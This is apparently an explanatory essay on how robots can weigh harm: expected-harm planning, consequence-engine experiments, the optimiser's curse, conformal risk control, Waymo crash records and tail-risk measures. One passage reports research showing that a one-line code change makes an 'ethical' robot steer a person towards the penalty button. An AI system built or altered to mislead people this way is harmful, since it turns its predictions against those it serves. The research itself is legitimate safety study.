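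The Utilibot's three chores each involve one of the leading causes of fatal accidents at home. Mopping can cause a fall. Making tea can cause a fire or a burn, so the robot has to check that the stove is off. Cleaning the kitchen counter can poison someone if the robot sprays food that was left there, so the designer gives that state a negative reward.

In a medical emergency, the Utilibot would call an ambulance, send the user's readings ahead, give her oxygen through a mask and offer her a chewable aspirin. Cloos describes these actions as non-threatening and recommends aspirin for strokes. But bleeding in the brain causes some strokes, and aspirin can make the bleeding worse. The Utilibot should therefore calculate the expected harm of giving aspirin before choosing to do so, as it does for mopping.

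The rewards in the MDP determine how the Utilibot weighs speed against safety. During a stroke, Cloos would give a high positive reward for reaching the phone or the patient and a strongly negative one for every other state, so that the robot doesn't take a cautious detour. But if all the other states are equally bad, the robot has no reason to slow down for a frail visitor on the way. The first version of the Utilibot would ignore her in any case, because it considers only one user. To handle the inhaler case, the robot would need a reward that includes her expected injuries.

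Cloos planned to train this first version in a laboratory home with enough sensors to treat its state as known. Utilibot 2.0 would work with less information, using a POMDP. It would measure pleasure and pain as well as physical health, with the help of a questionnaire, and it could suggest exercise or listen to the user's troubles. Utilibot 3.0 would aim at something close to happiness. It would also take a second person into account, using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

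This system is only a design. Cloos proposed tests, such as having the user act out the symptoms of a stroke or bringing an unfamiliar cleaning product into the house, but reported no results.

### A robot that simulates its next move

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested a robot that chooses actions by their predicted consequences. The robot, called A after Asimov, used a "consequence engine", a simulation of itself and its surroundings. Every half second, the engine started from the current positions and simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead for each. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, on a laptop connected to the robot by WiFi.

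Winfield and colleagues explain the choice with a simple example, in which a person is walking towards a hole in the ground. They score the danger from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal, with 4 for a low-speed collision:

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole. Standing still scores 10 for her because the engine also simulates what happens if the robot does nothing. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) treats such a failure to intercept someone as an indirect harm and a collision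 with them as a direct harm.

The engine predicts a single outcome for each action and doesn't use probabilities, so this rule isn't quite the expected-harm rule. Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, a philosopher whom Winfield consulted, considered the robot ethical in a limited sense. In comments in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), she wrote that it could take into account one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of its actions, which falls short of being able to choose the right action all things considered.

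In the experiments, a small wheeled robot called H took the place of the person. It drove straight towards a virtual hole 60 cm square, which it couldn't detect, and turned away from anything that came too close. A's software scored each possible move by how near it brought A to its goal and whether A would end up in the hole. When the simulation showed H in danger, moves towards H scored higher.

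When A was alone in the arena, it avoided the hole every time. When H was also there, A left its route, drove into H's path to make H turn away, and then continued to its goal. Winfield and colleagues report that this worked in every run, but they don't give the number of runs.

The setup made A's task much easier. An overhead camera system tracked the robots, and the simulation already contained the hole. A assumed that H would keep moving in a straight line, which was nearly true. H also always turned aside when A got close, whereas a person might try to walk around the robot or fall over it.

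### Two people in danger

Winfield and colleagues then added a second robot, H2, so that A faced two "people" heading for the hole from the same distance. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) gives the results of the 33 runs:

| Rescued | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

A had enough time to rescue at least one of them, but it often started towards one, turned towards the other and reached neither. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) attributes this to the continuously running engine, which allowed A to change its decision every half second. The successful runs depended on chance, because the robots never started in exactly the same place or at the same moment. A sometimes detected danger to one of them earlier and got a head start.

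A simplified example shows how switching wastes time. Suppose the robot is four steps from each of two people, and both will fall in after the time it takes to walk six steps. After one step towards the person on the left, the robot is three steps from her and five from the person on the right, with time for five more steps. It could still reach either, so both rescues score the same, and a small measurement error can make it turn back. One step later it is again four steps from each person, but now has time for only four steps. If it loses any time in turning, it will reach neither.

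None of these choices looks bad by itself. The engine scored each move separately, so it never compared going straight to one person with going back and forth between two. Its scores also left out how close each rescue was to failing. With five steps left, a person three steps away is more likely to be rescued than one five steps away. Scores based on probabilities would therefore have favoured the person A was already approaching.

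The robot can also commit to a plan and change it only if another is better by a set margin. Suppose the margin is 0.00005 in the inhaler case and the robot is passing slowly. If the visitor looked up, speeding up would reduce expected harm only from 0.00024 to 0.0002, so the robot would keep its plan. If she stepped into another room, speeding up would reduce it to 0.00015, and the robot would switch. Each time the robot keeps its plan, it accepts at most 0.00005 more expected harm than it could have had, by its own estimates.

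A robot that has committed to a target still has to keep observing. Starting over every half second also corrected A's mistakes about where H was going, which is one reason the single rescues worked so well. The robot should therefore update its predictions as often as it can but be slower to change its target.

Winfield and colleagues could have programmed A to favour one of the two, but they thought such a rule should come from ethicists. For an act utilitarian, two equally good rescues are both right, so the robot can choose at random as long as it then sticks to its choice.

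### Checking the rule, and reversing it

Later versions of the consequence engine have also been used only in the laboratory. In his 2025 talk, Winfield said that no ethical robots were in real-world use and that there probably wouldn't be any for some years.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the engine to make it possible to prove things about it. Their version keeps the actions with the least total severity for humans, then narrows these to the ones least bad for the robot, and finally chooses the one that brings the robot closest to its goal. They checked it with a model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach.

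The test world was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever the robot detected a human in danger and had a safe path to that human, the human didn't fall in. Even so, there was about a 72% chance that one of the two fell in. The robot always began by moving to a far corner, because that was the safe square nearest its goal. The hole was then often between the robot and the human it needed to reach.

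The proof and the 72% are consistent, because the proof covers only cases in which a safe path exists. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their engine simulates one action at a time, so it can't detect that an action will leave the robot with only bad options later. A policy for the whole task could choose a first move that kept both humans within reach.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the method to small humanoid NAO robots. About once a second, a separate "Ethical Layer" compared up to five destinations, including points where the robot could intercept the "human", again played by another robot. In four experiments, the robot avoided a dangerous place, went there when the human ordered it to, and left its route to stop the human from going there. In the last experiment, it stopped the human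 before carrying out an order.

To avoid needless switching, the layer imposes the best option only if it scores at least 0.2 more than the next best. In a dilemma with two equally good rescues, the layer would impose neither, and the robot would carry on with whatever it was doing. That helps if the robot is already on its way to one of the people, but not if it is heading elsewhere. Comparing the best option with the current one would avoid this problem. The experiments involved only one human, so they didn't test the margin in a dilemma.

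In other experiments with NAO robots, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how little it takes to turn such a robot against people. A "human" robot had to choose between two buttons, one of which brought a reward and the other a penalty. The robot with the Ethical Layer knew which was which. It could do nothing, go to either button or point to either one, and it predicted where each action would leave both robots. It then scored each robot's final position by

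q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where *d* is the distance in metres from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button and almost 1 a metre away. Write q_h for the human's score and q_e for the robot's own. One line of code determined which score the robot maximised:

| Score maximised | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| q_h | Pointed to the right button when the human headed for the wrong one |
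| q_e | Went to the right button itself, whatever the human did |
| −q_h | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the right one |

The predictions were the same in all three versions. Someone could likewise make an expected-harm planner choose the largest H(a) instead of the smallest, and better predictions would then make it more dangerous. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making the robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They didn't expect this to stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing such misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and requires governance backed by legislation.

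## When the estimates are wrong

In the inhaler example, passing the visitor slowly had the lowest expected harm, 0.00028, compared with 0.00065 for passing fast and 0.00090 for waiting. All three totals depend on probabilities that the robot can only estimate. A sensitivity analysis shows how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the choice.

Suppose the resident's asthma is worse or milder than the robot assumes, so all her probabilities of an attack should be multiplied by the same factor, *k*. Passing slowly is still better than waiting if

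0.00004 + 0.00024k < 0.00090k

which holds when *k* is above about 0.06. It is still better than passing fast if

0.00004 + 0.00024k < 0.00050 + 0.00015k

which holds when *k* is below about 5.1. The robot therefore makes the right choice even if it has overestimated her risk sixteenfold or underestimated it fivefold. The same limits apply to the severity of an attack, because the totals depend only on probability times severity. If every number for both people were wrong by the same factor, the choice would never change.

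An error in a single number can matter more:

| Estimate | Value used | The choice changes if the true value is | Error needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack, passing slowly | 0.0008 | above 0.0020 | 2.5 times too low |
| Chance of an attack, waiting | 0.003 | below 0.0009 | 3.2 times too high |
| Chance of a knock, passing fast | 0.01 | below 0.0026 | 3.8 times too high |
| Chance of a knock, passing slowly | 0.002 | above 0.0205 | 10 times too low |

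Errors can also combine. If the robot underestimates the resident's risk threefold and overestimates the visitor's twofold, neither error alone changes the choice, but together they act like a *k* of 6, and passing fast becomes the better option.

An estimation error only just large enough to change the robot's choice adds little expected harm, because the two actions are then nearly tied. With a *k* of 6, passing slowly has an expected harm of 0.00148 and passing fast 0.00140. With a *k* of 20, the figures are 0.00484 and 0.00350, so passing slowly is a serious mistake.

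### Predicted and observed harm from dropped objects

In their test of a simulated arm that sometimes dropped its load, Nguyen and colleagues scored each of the four paths by adding up, over its steps *t*,

V(x_t, x_{t−1}) + w × Σ_j Σ_i P(x_t, e_i, r_j | failure) × S(e_i, r_j)

V is the motion cost, which measures how far the joints move between one position, x_{t−1}, and the next, x_t. P is the probability that part *r_j* of the robot or its load harms the nearby person or thing *e_i* if the robot fails at that step, and S is the severity of that harm. The weight *w*, which they set to 1, determines how much safety counts relative to efficiency. The score leaves out the probability of failure because they assume some failures are inevitable.

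They estimate P from geometry:

1. Draw a box around the carried object and another around the thing that it might hit, with the sides of both boxes parallel to the axes of the room.
2. Look at both boxes from above and find the area where they overlap.
3. Divide this area by the area of the smaller box.
4. Use the result as the probability if the object is above the other thing or overlaps it in height. Otherwise the probability is zero.

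A cup with a footprint of 64 cm², half of it over a laptop, therefore has an estimated 0.5 probability of hitting the laptop. If the cup is 1 cm to the side of the laptop, the estimate is zero. But an object released by a moving arm doesn't fall straight down. If it is released at 0.5 m/s from a height of 30 cm, it lands about 12 cm further on and may then roll.

The simulator, FailBench, can also simulate dead or loose joints, noisy sensors and gripper failures, but this test covered only objects dropped at random moments. The last column below is calculated from the paper's results by adding the observed cost to the motion cost.

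| Path | Motion cost | Predicted safety cost | Predicted total | Observed safety cost | Motion cost plus observed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 | 4.90 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 | 6.88 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 | 2.23 |

Path 2 has the lowest predicted total, but under the observed costs it is the worst of the four paths and path 3 is the best. Path 3's predicted total is only 0.012 higher than path 2's, so raising the predicted safety cost of path 2 by 3% would have changed the choice.

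The predictions assume a failure and most of the runs had none, so the predicted and observed costs needn't be the same size. If the predictions were good, though, the ratio of observed to predicted cost would be about the same for every path, and adjusting *w* could correct for it. The observed cost is about 1.1 times the predicted cost for paths 3 and 4, but 10 times for path 1 and 13 times for path 2, so no single value of *w* can correct the predictions for every path.

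These ratios are rough because each path had only about 15 drops in 60 runs. One more hit on an object with a severity of 10 would raise a path's average by 10/60, or 0.17, which is more than the difference between paths 3 and 4. The difference between paths 2 and 3 is much larger. Path 3 would keep the lowest total for any weight on the observed harm between about 0.015 and 4.6. The simulation uses the same hand-set severities as the predictions, so it can't show whether those severities are right.

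### The optimiser's curse

A planner that picks the action with the lowest estimated harm will sometimes pick one that looks safest only because its estimate is too low. This happens more often when the estimates are noisier. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that someone who always chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average. By the same argument, the action with the lowest estimated harm will, on average, do more harm than estimated.

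Suppose three actions each have a true harm of 1, and the robot's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each estimate averages 1, but the robot chooses the action with the lowest estimate. The lowest of three such estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen action's estimate averages 1 − 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.58. With ten actions, the lowest estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, or about 0.23.

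Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the bias always goes in this direction. Applied to harm, the proof compares the action with the lowest estimated harm to the action with the lowest true harm. The first action's estimate is no higher than the second's, and its true harm is no lower. Its estimate minus its true harm is therefore never greater than the same difference for the second action. That difference averages zero for the second action, so the first action's estimate is, on average, no higher than its true harm. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes the same bias for a cost to be minimised and relates it to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits the noise in its training data.

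Errors that the actions share don't cause the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the estimates are of harm and their errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that the lower one is too low. If both estimates always err together, the chance is 50% and the bias disappears. When a robot uses the same severity for a scald in every action, the actions share any error in that number. A planner that compares thousands of trajectories would badly underestimate the harm of the one it chose if their errors were independent, but neighbouring trajectories share most of their errors.

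The bias also shrinks when the actions differ in true harm, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007 they corrected a column of figures that came from a faulty simulation. If the true harms are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and the errors are as before, the robot picks the safest action 73% of the time. Its estimate for the action it picks is too low by 0.27 on average, compared with the 0.11 implied by the original figures.

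In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish this bias from regret, the extra harm that results from choosing the wrong action. In the example, the chosen action's estimate averages about 0.39 and its true harm about 0.66, while the safest action has a true harm of 0.5, so the regret is about 0.16. Regret depends only on which action the robot picks, so correcting all the estimates by the same amount doesn't reduce it. In their simulated experiments, uncorrected estimates kept regret lowest, and no single correction was best for every purpose.

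Underestimating the harm of an action matters most when the robot compares that action with something else. A robot carrying tea, for example, has to decide whether the trip is worth the risk at all, and an expected harm of 0.39 might be low enough to go ahead when 0.66 isn't.

One remedy is to choose the action with one set of data and estimate its harm again with another. Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting, a method of this kind, works best when the options are similar. A planner that uses Monte Carlo simulation could select a trajectory with one set of samples and then calculate its collision probability from fresh ones. This removes the bias caused by chance in the first set, but not any error in the prediction model, which produced both sets.

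### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what was known beforehand. Suppose the true harms of actions of this kind follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the robot's estimate *y* for one action has an error with standard deviation *s*. The corrected estimate is

μ + b × (y − μ), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

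This is an average of μ and *y*, weighted toward the more precise of the two, as Senn (2008) explains for the best of several treatments. When *s* is small, *b* is close to 1 and the estimate hardly moves. When *s* is large, the estimate moves most of the way to μ.

If all the estimates are equally noisy and start from the same μ, this correction keeps their order. If some are noisier than others, it can change the choice. Suppose past actions had a mean harm of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the robot is choosing between a familiar hallway and one it has barely seen:

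| Route | Estimate | Error (standard deviation) | b | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hallway | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Unfamiliar hallway | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The unfamiliar hallway looked safer because the robot knew so little about it.

Ben-Haim asks where the prior distribution is supposed to come from. If it is wrong, the correction is wrong too. For the three actions with a true harm of 1, the right τ was zero because the actions were equally harmful. A robot that took τ to be 0.5 would move its average winning estimate only from 0.58 to 0.79. *SAGE* (2026), which tests prompts for language models, estimates μ and τ from its own test results. A robot could do the same with its records of many similar trips, but it would have no such records for a kind of accident it has never had.

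### Calibration

An estimate is unbiased if repeated estimates for the same action average out to its true harm. Estimates are calibrated if, across all the actions given the same estimate, the true harm averages out to that estimate. For example, when a calibrated robot puts the chance of an accident at 1%, an accident happens about 1% of the time. Shrinking an unbiased estimate toward the prior mean makes it calibrated if the prior is right.

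To check calibration, a designer groups the robot's past predictions by probability and compares each group with how often the predicted harm occurred. If the robot knocked into people on 3% of the occasions when it predicted a 1% chance of doing so, the designer can raise its 1% predictions to 3%.

Calibrated estimates aren't enough for a robot to choose well. Suppose one visitor in nine is frail and has a 1% chance of being knocked over, and the others have a 0.1% chance. A robot that predicts 0.2% for everybody is perfectly calibrated, because the average risk is (0.01 + 8 × 0.001)/9 = 0.002. But it has no reason to slow down more for a frail visitor, whose risk is ten times that of the others.

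### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control uses past errors to set how cautious a planner should be. In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, Iqbal and Kumar (2026) applied it to simulations of two damaged walking robots made by Unitree, the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid H1. The robots had up to three weakened joints, an extra load and less grip underfoot. On each mission, the planner could choose a direct route with three hazardous stretches, a mixed route with one, or a detour with none, or it could decline to go.

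A route counted as feasible if the robot's measured chance of completing it was at least 0.7. The robot attempted each stretch only twice from each starting position, so a route met this threshold only if both attempts succeeded on every stretch.

A model learned from 200 damaged robots how performance in two fairly safe test runs predicts success on each terrain. The planner multiplies these predicted chances along each route and takes the fastest route that reaches 0.7 plus a safety margin. If no route does, it declines. Iqbal and Kumar set the margin with another 100 robots. For each possible margin, they calculated the share of missions, L, on which each robot would have picked an infeasible route. They then chose the smallest margin for which

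(L₁ + L₂ + … + L₁₀₀ + 1) / 101 ≤ α

where α is the target. (A larger margin can occasionally make a choice worse, because the planner switches routes, so they use each robot's highest L at that margin or any stricter one.) The added 1 stands for a new robot that picks an infeasible route every time. For a target of 5%, the hundred shares can add up to at most 4.05.

They compared this planner with one whose model had learned to name the best route instead of predicting how each route would go. The table gives the percentage of missions that each planner declined, tested on 100 further robots of each type and averaged over 20 ways of dividing the other robots:

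| Target | Go2, predicts success | Go2, names a route | H1, predicts success | H1, names a route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 | 8.7 | 22.3 | 32.4 |
| 5% | 7.7 | 31.8 | 36.4 | 56.6 |
| 2% | 11.7 | 60.7 | 59.9 | 81.8 |

When the target gets stricter, the planner that predicts success can switch to the detour, while the other planner can only drop its preferred route and decline. Training the second planner with a fixed penalty for infeasible routes closed much of the gap between the two, but the best penalty was different for each target.

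At the 5% target, the planner that predicts success chose an infeasible route on 2.8% of missions with the Go2 and 4.1% with the H1. The guarantee limits how often the planner chooses an infeasible route, not how often the robot falls or hurts someone. It also counts declined missions in the total, so a robot that declined 90% of its missions and chose an infeasible route on half of the rest would meet the target. The H1's rate was 6.4% among the missions it accepted.

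Declining also counts as no loss at all, so in the inhaler example this measure would leave out the harm of waiting.

The guarantee holds on average over new robots of the same kind as the 100 used for calibration. For one way of dividing the robots, the H1's rate reached 5.7%. Iqbal and Kumar also tested 80 Go2 robots with worse damage, to which the guarantee doesn't apply. The planner that predicts success had an infeasible-choice rate of 3.5% but declined 46.6% of missions. All the tests were in simulation, and the results for whole routes combine separate runs on each terrain.

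The method is harder to use for rare injuries. Even if none of the calibration robots picks a bad route, the formula gives 1/101, so 100 robots aren't enough for a target below about 1%. If L measured serious injuries and the target were one in a million, the designer would need about a million robots with no serious injuries.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Suppose two robots each estimate a 1% chance of knocking someone over when passing them in a hallway. The first has knocked over two people in 200 passes. The second has never been in a hallway, and gives its initial guess the same weight as two passes of experience. If each robot then knocks over one person in its next ten passes, the first should raise its estimate to 3/210, or 1.4%, and the second to 1.02/12, or 8.5%.

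A single pass has the same expected harm for both robots. The first robot's uncertainty comes mostly from chance, so more experience will barely change its estimate. The second robot's uncertainty comes mostly from lack of knowledge, so it has much more to gain from looking, asking or trying something safe first.

Iqbal and Kumar found that, with the Go2, two test runs ranked hazardous terrain better than the average for all damaged robots did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test runs scored 0.87 and the average scored 0.67. Trying every hazard four times also scored 0.87, but took 36 runs and caused 17.5 falls per robot, compared with 0.05 in the two test runs.

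The planner also has a guard against unfamiliar robots. The model calculates a variance that grows as a robot's test results get less like those of the robots it was trained on. If the variance is higher than for about 95% of the calibration robots, the planner declines to act, however good the predicted chance of success. The guard should stop at most 5% of ordinary robots, but it isn't guaranteed to catch an unusual one. A damaged robot looks familiar if the damage doesn't show in two test runs. A similar guard would help when a person's position is so uncertain that the calculated collision probability is low.

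### Checking against real injuries

If a robot makes N trips without injuring anyone, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. It therefore takes about 3 million trips without a serious injury to show that such injuries happen on fewer than one trip in a million. Driverless taxis are among the few robots with a public record on that scale.

Waymo, which runs such taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

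| Crashes causing | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The percentages and mileage imply that the taxis had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and 3 serious ones where human drivers would have had about 58. Small counts vary a lot by chance, so a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, while for 183 the range is only about 157 to 212. Even 8.8 is 85% below 58, so the advantage over human drivers is clear if the 58 is right, but how often the taxis seriously injure someone is much less certain.

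The human crash rate is itself an estimate. According to Waymo, the US road safety agency NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo corrects for this in the first row. Without the correction, the difference would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries. It also adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, and the rate ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

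The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) gives the count as 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Injury crashes were 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction in all crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the taxis had driven few miles, they crashed slightly more often than people.

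Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the average driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes injure fewer people. Quartz (2026) adds that the taxis drive only on city roads mapped in advance. Waymo's crash record is therefore weak evidence of how the same software would do on an unmapped country road.

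These comparisons also test the fleet as a whole, not the estimates behind each choice. A planner could overestimate the risk of turning left, underestimate the risk of passing cyclists and still have a good overall record. The company could test the estimates by adding up the probabilities of serious injury that its software assigned over all those miles and comparing the sum with the 3 crashes that happened. A sum of 30 would mean the software was far too pessimistic. A sum of 0.3 would imply only about a 0.4% chance of three or more crashes, so the software would almost certainly be underestimating the risk. The published comparisons include crashes and miles but not these probabilities.

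Minor crashes can provide more data. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo has to report, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's velocity changed by less than 1 mph. An injury-risk curve can turn the change in velocity in each collision into a probability of serious injury, and the sum of these probabilities is much less subject to chance than a count of 3. However, the sum is only as accurate as the curve, which itself needs checking.

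Checking an estimate against accident records also requires a record of exposure, such as miles driven or trips made. In the IIHS study of driverless cars, Cruise had 50 crashes of the kind people report to the police and Zoox had 10, but the researchers couldn't calculate either company's crash rate because only Waymo's mileage was available. A household robot that made 20 trips a day would take about 410 years to complete 3 million trips. A thousand such robots could do so in five months if their software didn't change and someone recorded their trips.

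## Rare disasters and caution beyond the average

Expected harm depends only on probability times severity, so a small chance of a death can count the same as a large chance of a minor injury. Suppose a robot has to move a heavy wardrobe past someone. Carrying it upright has a 0.001 chance of killing the person and otherwise does no harm. Dragging it has a 0.1 chance of causing an injury with severity 0.01, a hundredth as bad as death. The expected harm is 0.001 either way, so a robot that minimises expected harm can pick either. Many people would drag the wardrobe, because the worst that could happen is a minor injury.

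A designer who agrees with them can give extra weight to tail risk, the risk from an action's worst, least likely outcomes. One way is to average the harm over only the worst 1% of cases. If the robot carries the wardrobe, a tenth of those cases are deaths and the rest are harmless, so the average is 0.1. If it drags the wardrobe, all of those cases are injuries of severity 0.01, so the average is 0.01.

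### Measures of tail risk

Write Z for the harm an action turns out to do and α for the share of cases that count as the tail. Two common measures are value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR):

VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z > z) ≤ α

CVaR_α(Z) = min over z of [z + E(max{0, Z − z}) / α]

VaR is the level of harm that the action exceeds with a probability of at most α. CVaR is the average harm over the worst share α of cases, which is the average worked out above for the wardrobe. A chance constraint is a limit on the probability of exceeding some level of harm *c*:

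P(Z > c) ≤ α

This is the same as requiring VaR_α(Z) to be at most *c*. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, also describe entropic value at risk, a more cautious measure that is never lower than CVaR:

EVaR_α(Z) = min over t > 0 of [ln(E(e^(tZ)) / α) / t]

With α = 0.01, the two ways of moving the wardrobe compare as follows:

| Measure | Carrying | Dragging |
|---|---|---|
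| Expected harm | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| VaR | 0 | 0.01 |
| CVaR | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Entropic VaR | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Worst case | 1 | 0.01 |

Carrying has the lower VaR, because a death with a probability of 0.001 is too rare to affect it. A chance constraint that allowed a 1% chance of any injury would likewise permit carrying and forbid dragging. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, consider chance constraints suitable for events that either happen or don't, such as collisions, but not for costs that vary in size, because the constraints don't account for how far a cost exceeds the threshold. A limit on CVaR is stricter. Since CVaR is never lower than VaR, keeping CVaR below *c* also satisfies the chance constraint.

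The result depends heavily on α. Over the worst 0.1% of cases, carrying has a CVaR of 1, and over the worst 10% the two actions tie again at 0.01. Whenever the chance of any harm is at most α, CVaR is expected harm divided by α. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives 0.1 as a typical value. At that value, a robot whose accidents all have probabilities far below 10% would rank its actions the same way by CVaR as by expected harm. CVaR makes more difference when the cost varies on every trip, like the distance to the nearest obstacle.

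A much smaller α can change the choice in an unexpected direction. In the inhaler example, a robot has to pass a frail visitor to reach a resident with asthma:

| Candidate action | Expected harm | CVaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass fast | 0.00065 | 0.063 | 0.175 |
| Pass slowly | 0.00028 | 0.028 | 0.244 |
| Wait | 0.00090 | 0.090 | 0.300 |

The worst outcome here is a severe asthma attack, and passing fast makes an attack least likely. A robot that considered only the worst 0.1% of cases would therefore pass the visitor fast and more than double the total expected harm.

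### Axioms for a robot's risk measure

Majumdar and Pavone ask which properties any sensible risk measure should have. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes the owner of a robot deposit enough money to cover the costs it may cause. The deposit, ρ(Z), is the measure of risk, so they assume that all costs are in money. They propose six axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
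| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A robot that costs less whatever happens shouldn't need a larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that cost |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for β ≥ 0 | Multiplying every cost by β only changes the units |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two robots together are no riskier than apart, since one may do well when the other fails |
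| Comonotone additivity | ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) if Z and Z′ rise and fall together | One robot can't make up for the other if they always fail together |
| Law invariance | If Z and Z′ have the same distribution, ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′) | Only the size and probability of the costs matter, not which event leads to which cost |

Some popular measures fail these tests. One adds the variance of the harm to its mean. Suppose one controller causes 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of harm with equal probability, and another causes 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The first never causes more harm than the second, but its harm varies more, so it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.44. A robot that minimizes this score would choose the second controller, which causes more harm on average.

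VaR is not subadditive, so the VaR of two risks together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. If each of two robots independently has a 0.8% chance of killing one person, each has a VaR of 0 deaths at the 1% level. Together they have about a 1.6% chance of causing at least one death, so their combined VaR is 1. Majumdar and Pavone give a case in which choosing the option with the lower VaR means accepting a 20% chance of a loss of 10 billion over a 20% chance of a loss of 3, because the first option's loss is 0.01 lower in a more likely outcome.

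Expected cost, CVaR and the worst case all satisfy the six axioms, and every other measure that satisfies them is a weighted average of CVaRs with different values of α. The axioms therefore rule out some bad ways of being cautious, but they don't show that a robot should be more cautious than it would be if it minimized expected cost. They also allow a robot to consider only the worst case, which is often too cautious to be practical. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of a car that would never leave the garage because it had to avoid any possibility of a crash.

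Any measure that satisfies the first four axioms also equals the highest expected harm over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR at the 1% level, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most 100. Under these distributions, the chance that carrying the wardrobe kills someone is at most 0.1, which gives the CVaR of 0.1. A designer who thinks her estimates of small probabilities may be far too low has a reason to use such a measure even if she cares only about average harm.

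CVaR can give inconsistent results when a robot learns something along the way. Suppose the robot will soon find out which of two equally likely hallways is open. Hallway A has a 25% chance of costing $10 and otherwise costs nothing, while hallway B always costs $5. Over the worst half of cases, each hallway averages $5. Before the robot knows which hallway is open, though, the worst half of all cases includes every $10 outcome and most of the $5 ones, and averages $6.25. With a limit of $6, the robot would reject the trip, even though it would accept it once it knew which hallway was open, whichever that was. Majumdar and Pavone solve this by applying the measure at each step to its values at the next step, which gives $5 here. They admit that the result is harder to interpret. Expected cost doesn't have this problem, because the average of the later averages is the overall average.

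### Risk-aware rulebooks

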